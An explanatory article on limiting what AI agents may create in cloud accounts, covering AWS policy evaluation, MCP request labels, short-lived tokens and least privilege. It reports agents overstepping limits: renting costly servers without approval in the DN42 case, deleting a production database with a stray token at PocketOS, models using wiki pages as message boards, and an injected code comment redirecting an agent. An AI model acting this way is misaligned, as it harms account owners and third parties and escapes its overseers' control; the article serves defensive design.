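# Scoped credentials and resource-creation limits for AI agents that provision cloud infrastructure

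## What does an agent need in order to create cloud infrastructure?

Scoped credentials and resource-creation limits control what an AI agent may build in a cloud account, how much, and for how long. An agent here means a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model proposes a call, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next call. If those tools include a cloud provider's management interface, the agent can create servers, databases and public web addresses. Providers designed most of these controls for employees and conventional software, before such agents existed. Engineers are now adapting them to agents, which work at the speed of software but choose their own steps.

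A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare rents out computing capacity, storage and networking from its own data centres. To get a server, the customer's software sends a request over the internet to the provider's application programming interface (API), a published set of operations that the provider will carry out for anyone with the right permission. Whatever a request creates in the account is called a resource. A simple resource, such as a storage bucket (a named container for files), usually exists within seconds. A bucket can hold personal data and, if its settings permit, answer traffic from the whole internet. Providers charge for servers by the hour, for buckets by the volume of data stored, and for small functions by the call. Because there is no purchase order or delivery, the process has no natural pause in which a second person might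 notice a mistake.

According to Cloudflare (2026), a coding agent needs an account, a way to pay, and an API token before it can put an application online. The account holds the resources and is billed for them. The token is a credential, a string that proves who is making a request. People used to arrange all three for the agent, but Cloudflare now also lets agents open accounts on a user's behalf.

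Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) describes a trial of the simplified sign-up by Micah Walter, a solutions architect at AWS. Walter logged in with a Google account, pasted a block of text into a coding agent, and asked for a web service that returns a new sequential number on every request. The agent presented some design options, then created a function, a database table and a web endpoint. A few minutes later the service was live at a public address. Walter wrote no permission rules; the agent and AWS's defaults determined what each component could access. The trial shows that the process doesn't require a person to review the permissions, but an employee's demonstration of a tiny task is weak evidence that agents do this reliably.

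### Principal, credential and policy

Cloud permissions involve a principal, a credential and a policy. The principal is the identity that makes a request, whether a person, a program or an agent. The credential proves which principal it is. The policy is the set of rules, enforced by the provider, that determines which actions the principal may take, on which resources and under what conditions. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, compares the three to a traveller, a passport and a visa. As the comparison suggests, anyone who obtains an agent's credential can act as that agent, and an agent without a policy can prove its identity but do nothing else.

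Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". When a developer lends an agent their personal credential, the developer remains the principal, so the provider attributes every bucket the agent creates or deletes to the developer.

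### A small task for a photo site

The developer of a photo-sharing site might ask an agent to create one storage bucket, one nightly job, one web route and one small compute function in the site's test environment. A compute function is code that the provider runs on demand, so the customer doesn't have to manage a server. On AWS, this task requires a short list of permissions.

| Resource | What it does for the site | Main permissions on AWS |
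|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | Holds uploaded photos | `s3:CreateBucket` |
| Compute function | Makes a thumbnail of a photo | `lambda:CreateFunction`, `iam:PassRole` |
| Nightly job | Runs the function on photos that still lack a thumbnail | `scheduler:CreateSchedule`, `iam:PassRole` |
| Web route | Lets a browser ask for a thumbnail | `apigateway:POST`, `lambda:AddPermission` |

The agent also needs to read the resources it has created to check that they work. The `iam:PassRole` permission needs particular care. A role is an identity with its own permissions that a person, program or resource can take on temporarily. `iam:PassRole` lets the agent attach an existing role to the function, which then runs with that role's permissions.

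Creating the photo site's test environment uses perhaps a dozen of the more than 15,000 API operations that AWS offers. The agent has no reason to delete a database, launch a large server, read another team's buckets or change anything in production. It has no reason to create identities either. *How IAM works*, AWS's introduction to its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), mentions more than 40 actions on user identities alone, including `CreateUser` and `DeleteUser`, and the task requires none of them.

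### The path of one request

Suppose the agent starts with the bucket and uses the AWS MCP Server. AWS hosts this server to give agents access to its API through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and services. The model has no connection to AWS, so it writes structured text that names a tool, `call_aws`, and gives the details for creating the bucket, including its name and region. The program around the model reads that text and, depending on its settings, asks the developer for approval before sending anything.

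A small proxy program on the developer's laptop then signs the request with the developer's AWS credentials. The signature is a code computed from the request and a secret key, so AWS can confirm who holds the key without the key leaving the laptop. The MCP server verifies the signature and adds two labels, which AWS calls context keys. One shows that the request came through an AWS-run MCP server, and the other identifies which server. The MCP server then forwards the request to the storage service. Under the model AWS described in March 2026, the storage service decides whether to allow the request, using the same policies that govern any other request.

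To decide whether to allow a request, AWS considers the action, the principal, the resource and details such as its tags (labels that the customer attaches), and circumstances such as the internet address and the time. It refuses the request by default, and allows it only if some policy explicitly allows it and no policy explicitly denies it. If an administrator has also set a ceiling on permissions, such as an organisation policy above the account or a permission boundary on a single identity, the ceiling must allow the request too. The main exception is the root user, the login that comes with the account itself. Its requests within the account generally succeed regardless of these rules, so a root credential is the least suitable one to give an agent.

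Those facts do not include the developer's instruction, the model's reasoning, or the web page the agent read a minute earlier. A request to create a bucket for thumbnails is identical to a request to create one for stolen customer records, except perhaps for the bucket's name. The check can determine whether this principal may create buckets here, but not whether anyone wanted this one.

If the request passes, the storage service creates the bucket and returns a confirmation, which the surrounding program gives to the model as the result of its tool call. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the call. If the request fails, the model receives an access-denied error the same way and may stop and report the problem or look for another way to finish the job.

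### Several routes to one interface

The MCP server is only one way for an agent to create cloud infrastructure. An agent can also run the provider's command-line tool in a terminal, write a program that calls the API directly or through one of the provider's code libraries, or operate the web console with simulated clicks. Another option is infrastructure as code, in which files declare which resources should exist. A tool such as Terraform compares these files with its own record of what exists (the state file) to work out the necessary requests, and lists the proposed changes (the plan) before making them. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compares the provider's API to an operating system's system calls, which every program must use to get anything done. Every action the cloud permits a user to take ultimately requires a call to that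 API.

Yang and colleagues also built an agent for each of four routes and set them to create virtual machines on Azure, with eight attempts at each of three tasks. The command-line agent succeeded every time, in 1.6 steps on average, and the Terraform agent did so in two. The agent that wrote programs with Azure's Python library succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts. The agent that clicked through the web console succeeded in one third and needed 46 steps on average. The agents ran on GPT-4-generation models, so their success rates are out of date. The gap in steps should last longer, because one command can replace dozens of clicks.

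When AWS released its MCP server for general use in May 2026, it observed that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use the command line rather than infrastructure as code, and that they write permission policies far broader than necessary.

AWS's MCP server adds two labels to requests, which AWS presents as a way to tell AI actions from human ones. An administrator can use them, for example, to let a developer delete buckets but refuse any deletion that arrives through the MCP server. However, the labels only show that a request came through that server. A coding agent with terminal access can run the ordinary delete command from the same laptop with the same credentials, and the rule won't apply because that request carries no MCP label. The MCP server itself uses the caller's credentials, and AWS notes that a call through it needs the same permissions as a direct one. A limit meant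 to hold on every route therefore has to attach to the principal, which means the agent needs an identity separate from the developer's.

### Least privilege

The standard answer to how much such an identity should be able to do is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out fifty years ago. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the original page for students of computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, makes unintended uses less likely by reducing the ways in which privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. A companion principle, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is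 to deny access by default, as AWS's permission check does. Mistakes are then easier to notice, because if the photo-site agent lacks a permission it needs, the task fails and the developer finds out within minutes, whereas an unnecessary permission doesn't stop the task and may go unnoticed for years.

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job needs before it starts. Walter's agent chose its design, including the database table, after it had the credential. An administrator who wants a tight policy must settle the design first, as in the photo-site task, which names its four resources. Otherwise, the administrator has to grant enough permissions for several designs, and some will go unused.

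### The confused deputy

A program whose permissions fit its job can still be made to use them for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a directory named SYSX, where the compiler itself was stored. The operators therefore gave it the right to write files in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The customer had no authority over that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from both its operator and its user, and could not express which it meant to use for a given request. The code had been correct until the operators added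 the extra right. Tymshare first patched the system so that a program could declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a particular file and authorise its use. The customer would then have needed to supply a token for the billing file, which they did not have.

A coding agent can be misled in the same way as Tymshare's compiler, but by many more people. It acts on the developer's authority while reading code comments, web pages and error messages that strangers may have written. Suppose a comment in the photo site's code tells agents to add a second web route that serves every uploaded photo to anyone who asks. The model may recognise the trick, which the compiler could not do, but if it doesn't, the agent sends the request under the developer's signature and the provider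 accepts it. Least privilege helps only up to a point, because the agent needs permission to create web routes for its real task, just as the compiler needed permission to write its statistics.

### Five kinds of limit

The developer of the photo site, or the administrator of its cloud account, can constrain the agent from outside the model in five ways. First, they can issue credentials that allow only the dozen operations the agent needs and expire after, say, an hour. Second, they can cap spending and the number of resources, so that the agent can't create a thousand buckets when it needs one. Third, they can confine the work to a separate test account and require names and tags that show who owns each resource. Fourth, they can require the agent to declare its changes in writing, so that a colleague or a program can review them before the agent sends any requests. Fifth, they can set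 limits based on what can be undone, which includes whether a deleted bucket stays recoverable for a few days and which changes nobody can reverse.

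## Why is unlimited authority to create resources dangerous?

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day while preparing to scan DN42, a volunteer-run hobby network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the original account. DN42's members link their machines over encrypted connections and run the same routing and naming systems as the internet's backbone, mostly to learn how those systems work. Many of the machines are small rented servers.

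### The DN42 case

On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on DN42's code-hosting site. It said it was an AI agent whose user wanted "an index of the network", and asked an administrator to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The volunteers pointed the agent to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission to write code. The owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance from Lan Tian's account.

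The agent then submitted a formal proposal to scan the address block fd00::/8 every hour. It had chosen five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection, along with load balancers (which spread traffic over several servers) and compute functions. No hardware could have completed the scan, because an address has 128 bits and the block fixes only the first eight, which leaves 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. One DN42 member estimated that the five servers together would take around a thousand years to check a single subnet of 2^64 addresses, and the block contains 2^56 such subnets. The attempt, which the agent described as "unobtrusive", could still have done damage, since members' own connections carry between 100 megabits and one gigabit per second and the agent planned to send 100 gigabits per second.

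The agent created the servers without waiting for approval. It reminded the volunteers several times that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Port scans are fairly common on DN42 and many members don't mind them, but this one looked hostile, so the members tacitly agreed to waste the agent's tokens and its AWS budget. They asked it to calculate how long the scan would take and to set up an opt-out procedure. The agent built a website that gave each participant a "Network Color and Happiness Level". After about 24 hours the operator shut the agent down, complaining of charges on their card. Soon afterwards, an email to the DN42 mailing list asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover the bill, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

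The operator said the agent had repeatedly applied the same template in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service. Applying an unchanged template to an existing set of resources does nothing, but using it to start a new set creates a second copy of every server, load balancer and function. Some duplication must have happened, because such a server rents for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, so five cost at most $360 a day. Even the 30 servers that one annoyed member mentioned would have cost about $2,000. Load balancers, functions and outgoing traffic, which the volunteers deliberately drove up, may account for the rest. None of the messages quoted in the published accounts itemises the bill. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* cites community estimates that a $5-a-month server would have been enough, presumably for a scan of the addresses actually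 in use.

The agent asked before writing to a repository because its instructions told it to, although such a write costs nothing and a maintainer can reject it. Apparently no instruction or permission rule made it ask before renting servers. The published accounts mention only one restriction on the AWS key, its expiry date, which the agent took as a deadline for finishing the work. The operator proposed to start again with a smaller agent, a restricted key and a cap on scanning speed, but also concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42's members banned the agent and now admit only real people.

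### What creating adds to reading

An agent that can only read can still do serious harm, such as by exposing customer records or passwords, but each read request ends when the answer arrives. A request to create something leaves behind a resource that can incur charges, run code or accept requests from strangers long after the agent has moved on to other work. The photo site's small task includes an example of each resulting hazard.

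| Hazard | How it could arise at the photo site |
|---|---|
| Cost without a natural stop | The agent rents a large server to make thumbnails faster, and AWS charges for it every hour, even when nobody uploads a photo. |
| Schedules and servers that outlast the session | The nightly job runs for months after the developer drops the project. |
| Routes that expose private things | The web route returns original photos, including unpublished ones, to anyone who has the address. |
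| New identities that enlarge authority | After AWS refuses it access to a bucket, the agent creates a role with full access and attaches it to the function. |
| Abandoned resources that nobody owns | Three trial buckets remain in the account, and no colleague knows whether it is safe to delete them. |
| Burdens on third parties | The function retries a failed download without pausing and floods the outside site that hosts the photo. |

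A rented server adds charges to the account until someone ends the rental, even if the server does nothing useful. Some resources also let outsiders run up the bill. Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, relays a case that didn't involve an AI agent. Maciej Pocwierz only created an empty storage bucket, but its name happened to match a placeholder in a widely used program. Copies of that program sent the bucket 100 million requests in a day. AWS charged $5 per million, even for requests it refused, though it gave Pocwierz a refund and agreed that the rule needed changing.

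When a credential expires, the resources created with it remain. If the DN42 operator had waited for the AWS key to expire, the servers would have kept running and AWS would have kept charging for them. The photo site's nightly job would also keep running, because the scheduler starts it under the job's own role, without the agent's credential. Ending a session cleanly therefore requires a list of everything the agent made, and an agent that crashes halfway may not leave one. In *AWS Bill Shock Preventer*, instructions that AWS publishes for an agent that looks for waste, Jamison (2026) calls surprise bills one of the most common complaints among startups. That agent searches for idle and "zombie" resources and for untagged infrastructure. Besides adding to the bill, a forgotten function keeps its role and its access to the photos while nobody updates its code.

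An administrator who watches only spending may miss new identities and exposed routes, because a role costs nothing on AWS and a route that few people visit costs almost nothing. Closing an exposed route doesn't retrieve the photos that strangers have already downloaded.

Outsiders have the least protection, because the limits on a cloud account exist mainly for its owner. A budget protects whoever pays the bill, and permission to launch servers usually doesn't limit how much traffic those servers may send to someone else's network. At DN42, the people the scan could have harmed had no control over the agent's AWS account, and they spent a day dealing with it. The problem extends beyond hobbyists. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI's models, during training and evaluation, posted material on other people's websites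 that the owners then had to clean up. In one example, models used public wiki pages as shared message boards.

### Are these ordinary automation mistakes?

Engineers were making most of these mistakes before they had agents. A Chinese-language post on AWS's blog lists several ways to lose control of a cloud bill: a bug that creates servers in an endless loop, a program that crashes before releasing its resources, and large temporary servers forgotten after a project ends. Customers often discover these problems only when the monthly bill arrives. Thieves can exploit the same broad permissions. InfoQ describes a three-person agency, normally billed $10 to $15 a month, that was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to run AI models. The keys gave access to every model on the service, although the agency's application needed only a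 cheap one.

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an AWS outage the previous December to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Docker, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI". InfoQ similarly argues that controls which have existed for years would have reduced the DN42 incident to a refused request. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells gateways for checking agents' tool calls, cautions that outsiders don't know whether the DN42 operator had set any budget alert. Kelly says the case therefore shows what happens without an effective control, but not that a particular control failed.

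The objection is largely right about the remedy, since AWS can refuse an oversized server whether a person, a script or an agent requests it. It is less convincing about how much authority to grant, because agents differ from both scripts and employees.

Someone reviewing a conventional deployment script can see before it runs that it requests five servers of a certain size, and can check it for bugs. The DN42 operator asked only for an index of a network, and the agent chose the 48-processor servers and load balancers while working. A reviewer could not have learned of them from the operator's instruction, so the only reliable guide to what the agent might build was the list of permissions on its key.

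The agent's choices also depend on its interpretation of the task, which can shift as it works. In a day, the DN42 agent went from indexing a network to scanning a block of addresses too large to scan, and then to rating volunteers' happiness, partly because strangers in a chat channel asked it to. A deployment script would not have acted on those requests. An agent can also misread a task without outside influence. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on a remote computer while travelling in Europe. The agent reviewed the same data repeatedly, and OpenAI charged Albergotti's card $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of nearly $500. Codex said it had taken the prompt "too literally", though it had written that prompt itself. The charges were for model use, not cloud resources, but the same loop with permission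 to create servers would have left servers behind.

An agent makes fresh decisions at nearly the speed of a script. Employees also exercise discretion, but slowly enough for a colleague to question them, and scripts act quickly but only as written. Docker, which sells isolated environments for running agents, makes a related point about Kiro, that Amazon had given it a human operator's permissions in a system that relied on colleagues to ask "are you sure?" Speed is the difference people mention most, but on its own it is the weakest, since a faulty script is fast too. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a post on a consultancy's website, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent met a corrupted record, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct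 the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. A script with a bad retry rule could have done the same.

People can't be relied on to catch overspending later. *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, by Jacobs, reports that an Amazon project using a Claude model to match authors with product listings went 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. Senior engineers called such errors "catastrophically expensive", where similar ones in conventional software had been "trivially cheap". Amazon objected that the Financial Times, which first reported the figures, had cherry-picked small, isolated examples. The overruns came from calls to AI models, and they suggest that even an organisation with every means of tracking its own cloud costs can overlook a large one. Cloud billing figures also arrive hours after the spending.

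The DN42 operator hoped for a better agent, and a stronger model would probably have noticed that 2^120 addresses are too many to scan and might have rented one small server. But more capable agents are also better at getting around obstacles. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to a highly capable internal research model. OpenAI concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An operator who upgrades the model but leaves its permissions unlimited may see fewer foolish purchases, but still can't be sure what the agent will do when a task proves difficult.

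### What the incident record can show

A single well-described incident is enough to show that a failure is possible, and often what led to it, but it provides little evidence of how common such failures are. Public accounts of agent incidents come mostly from people who suffered one, witnessed one or sell a remedy, and nobody publishes a count of the runs in which an agent created what it was asked to and then stopped. Without that count, the number of runaway bills is hard to interpret, because a hundred would be alarming in ten thousand runs but not in a billion.

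The evidence is weak even for the DN42 case. It has one main witness, Lan Tian, and the operator who reported the size of the bill was asking for donations and so had a reason to exaggerate. Kelly found that the original request and the email are not public, and that Lan Tian's account gives the total as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10. One DN42 member suspected a scam from the first message, and a commenter on the forum Hacker News wondered whether it was all performance art. The technical explanation is still plausible, because applying a template twice is an easy mistake and AWS would charge for both copies.

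Collections of incidents have further problems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world damage, but Cyera sells data security and benefits if customers find the number worrying. Its chart also shows 10 cases of financial harm, while its text gives 19. On either figure, deletions of data and code make up about half the total. Agents may delete things more often than they overspend, or people may notice and report deletions more, because a missing database interrupts work at once while an unneeded server can run unnoticed for months. People noticed and reported it when agents wiped out data at the software company PocketOS and the course provider DataTalks.Club in 2026. Some entries are also loosely put together in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and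 Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026) combines fabricated references in academic papers with users' unexpected costs from leaving an agent running, in a summary labelled as AI-generated.

The companies that run the models hold far better records, and their disclosures suggest that public records miss a great deal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October 2026 and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. Cloud providers could help supply the missing count of runs in which nothing went wrong. AWS, for instance, could use its MCP labels to publish how many resources agents create through MCP and how many of these their owners delete within a day.

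## How can a credential be limited to one task?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk rented from the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent deleted the volume with a single request in nine seconds, which also removed the backups because they were on the same volume.

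Railway confirms the request but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had the same blanket authority. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but that this one had the broadest access, covering the whole account. Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made it obvious which kind to pick. The company offers four levels of token access.

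| Level | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace, a team's shared area |
| Project token | One environment, such as staging, in one project |
| OAuth (access that a user grants to an application on a consent screen) | The workspaces or projects the user selects, with the rights of a viewer or member, or for workspaces an administrator |

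A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, because Railway accepts such a token only for requests to that environment. But Crane needed to manage domains, presumably those of the live service, and the narrowest token that allows this is a project token for production. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes no way to restrict a project token to certain actions, so even that token could probably have deleted the production volume. Railway did offer scoped tokens, contrary to Crane's claim, although Crane was right that none were limited to domains.

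Nobody had given the agent this token. The developer of the photo site could issue a perfectly narrow credential and still have the same accident if the agent can read a file containing an old administrator key. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue". That is true at most of an agent with no other way to reach Railway, such as a terminal and a stray token.

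When asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but a staging-only token would have made the guess correct. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data within three days. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours.

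### The dimensions of scope

A credential can be narrow in one respect and unlimited in another. Its scope has at least five dimensions.

| Dimension | The PocketOS token | A credential for the photo-site task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Everything the user could do through Railway's API | The six main permissions for the task, and a few for reading the results |
| Resources | Everything in the account | One bucket, one job, one route and one function |
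| Environment | Staging and production | The test environment |
| Duration | Long-lived | One hour |
| Caller | Anyone who holds the token | The agent's own session |

Limiting a credential to specific resources is harder when the agent creates them than when it only uses them. The photo site's bucket doesn't exist when the administrator writes the policy, so the policy has to identify it by, for instance, the start of its name or a required tag.

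A policy that limits requests to one region can also fail to control where resources are created. AWS divides its service into regions, such as Ireland or Northern Virginia, and a policy can test which region a request is sent to. According to the list of AWS condition keys (the facts about a request that a policy can test), this test covers only where the request goes. A request sent to a permitted region can create a bucket in a different one, unless the policy also restricts the bucket's location.

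People most often leave out limits on who can use a credential. Railway's tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. AWS policies can restrict requests to certain IP addresses. This stops a thief elsewhere from using a stolen key, but it doesn't stop an agent on the developer's laptop from using the developer's key, because the agent's requests come from the same address as the developer's.

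### How AWS combines policies

On AWS, four kinds of policy can limit what an agent does with a role. The role's own policy grants permissions, and the other three can only restrict them. A session policy is a list of permissions that a program attaches when it requests temporary credentials for the role, and it expires with them. A permission boundary sets the most that one role may do, and an organisation policy sets the most that anyone in an account may do. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as an intersection, the set of permissions that appear in all four policies. An explicit denial in any policy removes a permission even if all four allow it.

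If R, S, B and O are the sets of permissions that the role policy, session policy, boundary and organisation policy allow, and D is the set that any of them explicitly denies, the agent's effective permissions are:

E = (R ∩ S ∩ B ∩ O) − D

Suppose the photo site's administrator wrote one role for several kinds of test work, and the developer attached a fairly broad session policy. The role and the session policy would then each exclude different permissions.

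| Permission | Role policy (R) | Session policy (S) | Boundary (B) | Organisation policy (O) | Explicit denial (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six main permissions for the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| `dynamodb:CreateTable` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| `sqs:CreateQueue` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| `iam:CreateRole` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |
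| `ec2:RunInstances` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| `s3:DeleteBucket` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The agent can't create a database table, because the session policy doesn't include that permission. It can't create a message queue either, because the role lacks the permission, even though the session policy allows it. The boundary prevents it from creating roles, and the organisation policy prevents it from renting servers. Every policy allows it to delete buckets, but one also contains a denial, which overrides the permission. The agent is left with the six main permissions for the task: `s3:CreateBucket`, `lambda:CreateFunction`, `lambda:AddPermission`, `iam:PassRole`, `scheduler:CreateSchedule` and `apigateway:POST`.

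Each permission pairs an action with the resources it applies to. If the role may create buckets with any name but the session policy covers only names that begin with `photo-test-`, the agent can create only buckets with that prefix. Limiting the resources matters even more for `iam:PassRole`, which should cover only the role that the thumbnail function needs.

The formula has an exception for resources that have their own policies, such as a bucket policy that lists who may read the bucket. Within a single account, AWS takes the union of the permissions in the resource's policy and the role's policy, not their intersection. Depending on the type of principal, AWS may also allow a request that the session policy or the boundary leaves out. Suppose the photo site has a bucket of customer records, and its bucket policy lets the agent's session read them. The agent could then read those records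 even though the administrator left them out of the session policy. An explicit denial would still block the agent, so it is safer than an omission for anything the agent must never touch.

### Other providers

Hutchings and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement at Cloudflare. A policy there consists of a principal, a role that defines the permitted actions, and a scope that determines where they apply. (In AWS, a role is an identity rather than a list of actions.) The scope used to be either the whole account or one zone, meaning a domain and its settings. For some products it can now be an individual resource, but the five resource types in Cloudflare's latest expansion all concern staff access to internal applications, so they don't help a developer confine an agent to one bucket or one function.

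Cloudflare has also given its new tokens a recognisable prefix and a checksum, so scanning tools can identify them reliably. GitHub, the code-hosting site, checks every commit for them, and Cloudflare automatically revokes any that appear in a public repository. This wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose token was in a local file.

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud use a similar combination. Azure assigns a role to a principal at a scope, which can be as broad as a group of subscriptions or as narrow as one resource. Google Cloud grants roles on an organisation, a folder, a project or, for many services, a single resource. On both, permissions pass down from broader levels to narrower ones, so giving an agent a narrow role on one bucket does little to limit the agent if it already has a broad role on the whole project.

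### Assuming that the agent will use every permission

AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, whatever they intended the permission for. The agent's code shows which tools the model has, but not which ones it will choose or how it will use them.

The guidance describes several ways an agent's permissions could lead to harm. An agent that cleans up temporary files might mistake production data for temporary data. One that looks for savings might mistake a busy bucket for an unused one and delete its contents. Text from an outsider might cause an agent that only needs to query a database to change it. The agent's tools are also a risk. Even if the model makes no mistake, someone could tamper with a software component of an MCP server and use the agent's credentials to copy data elsewhere.

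AWS concludes that an administrator should ask how much harm the agent could do outside its intended use, as well as what it needs. For example, the photo-site agent might reasonably need `s3:DeleteObject` to remove its test images, and an administrator who read least privilege narrowly would grant the permission. An administrator who also considered the potential harm would check which buckets the permission covers. If it covers all of them, one mistaken deletion could remove customers' photos.

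Developers' own credentials are poorly suited to limiting an agent to one task. AWS notes that a developer's role often includes every storage operation because the developer can recognise production data and decide what is safe to delete. An agent that uses the same role can perform all of those operations but lacks the developer's judgement about what to delete.

### Agents one can program and assistants one can only configure

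How precisely a developer can narrow an agent's permissions depends on whether they control its code. AWS distinguishes code-controlled agents, which the customer builds or can modify, from configuration-bound agents, such as the coding assistants Claude Code and Kiro, where the customer can change only the settings.

If the photo site's developer had written the agent, its code could request new credentials for each tool call:

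1. The model asks for the tool that creates a bucket.
2. The surrounding code asks AWS's Security Token Service for temporary credentials for the agent's role. It attaches a session policy that allows only `s3:CreateBucket`, and only for names beginning with `photo-test-`.
3. AWS returns credentials that expire after a set time, such as an hour.
4. The code creates the bucket with those credentials. For the nightly job, it requests a different set.

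If the model makes a mistake in one step, it then can't use the permissions meant for another. But this protection depends on keeping the model away from the code's own credentials. If the model can run commands in the same environment as the code, it may be able to request the role itself without the session policy, and would then have all the permissions the role's own policy allows.

With an off-the-shelf assistant, the developer names a role in a configuration file before the session starts, and the assistant uses it for everything. AWS recommends separate roles for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent roles for people. The assistant's settings don't force the developer to choose an agent role, and an administrator role is often already set up on the laptop. The security team can put a permission boundary on the agent roles, but that doesn't help if the developer picks another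 role. A boundary on the developer's ordinary role would also restrict the developer's own work. An organisation policy applies whichever role the developer picks, but it covers the whole account, so it has to allow everything that people and programs there legitimately need.

### Marking requests that come through MCP

The two labels that AWS's managed MCP servers add to requests partly solve this problem, because a policy can use them to restrict requests through MCP more tightly than the developer's own, even when both use the same role. They appear in policies as the condition keys `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which is true for a request through any of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which contains the name of the specific server. AWS sets the keys itself, so a caller can't forge them. An organisation that runs its own MCP server has to add an equivalent label in the server's code,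 so the label is only as trustworthy as that code.

These conditions are easy to get wrong. AWS published an example policy intended to make agents manage EKS, its service for running containers, only through the EKS MCP server. The policy denies any EKS request whose MCP server name is not that of the EKS server. A developer's direct request has no server name, and AWS treats a missing value as "not equal", so the policy blocks that request too. A similar policy in AWS's guidance on agent access avoids this by applying the denial only to requests that came through an MCP server.

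The keys cover only requests that pass through AWS's managed MCP servers, so the underlying role must itself be narrow.

AWS classifies the requests that its MCP servers forward as data events, which CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records only if the customer has enabled data event logging. After an accident, an administrator who hasn't enabled it may find no record of the agent's actions.

### Short-lived credentials

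If a credential expires soon, a thief or an agent that finds it can use it only briefly. Since 2026, developers have been able to connect an assistant to AWS's MCP server by signing in through a browser. AWS then issues an access token that lasts one hour and a refresh token that the assistant can use to get new access tokens for up to 12 hours. Each refresh token works only once. If anyone uses it again, AWS cancels all the session's refresh and access tokens, so a copied token is likely to be detected. The access token contains encrypted AWS credentials that the assistant can't read.

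The sign-in gives the assistant the same permissions as the developer. If an administrator signs in, the assistant has an administrator's permissions for as long as the tokens last.

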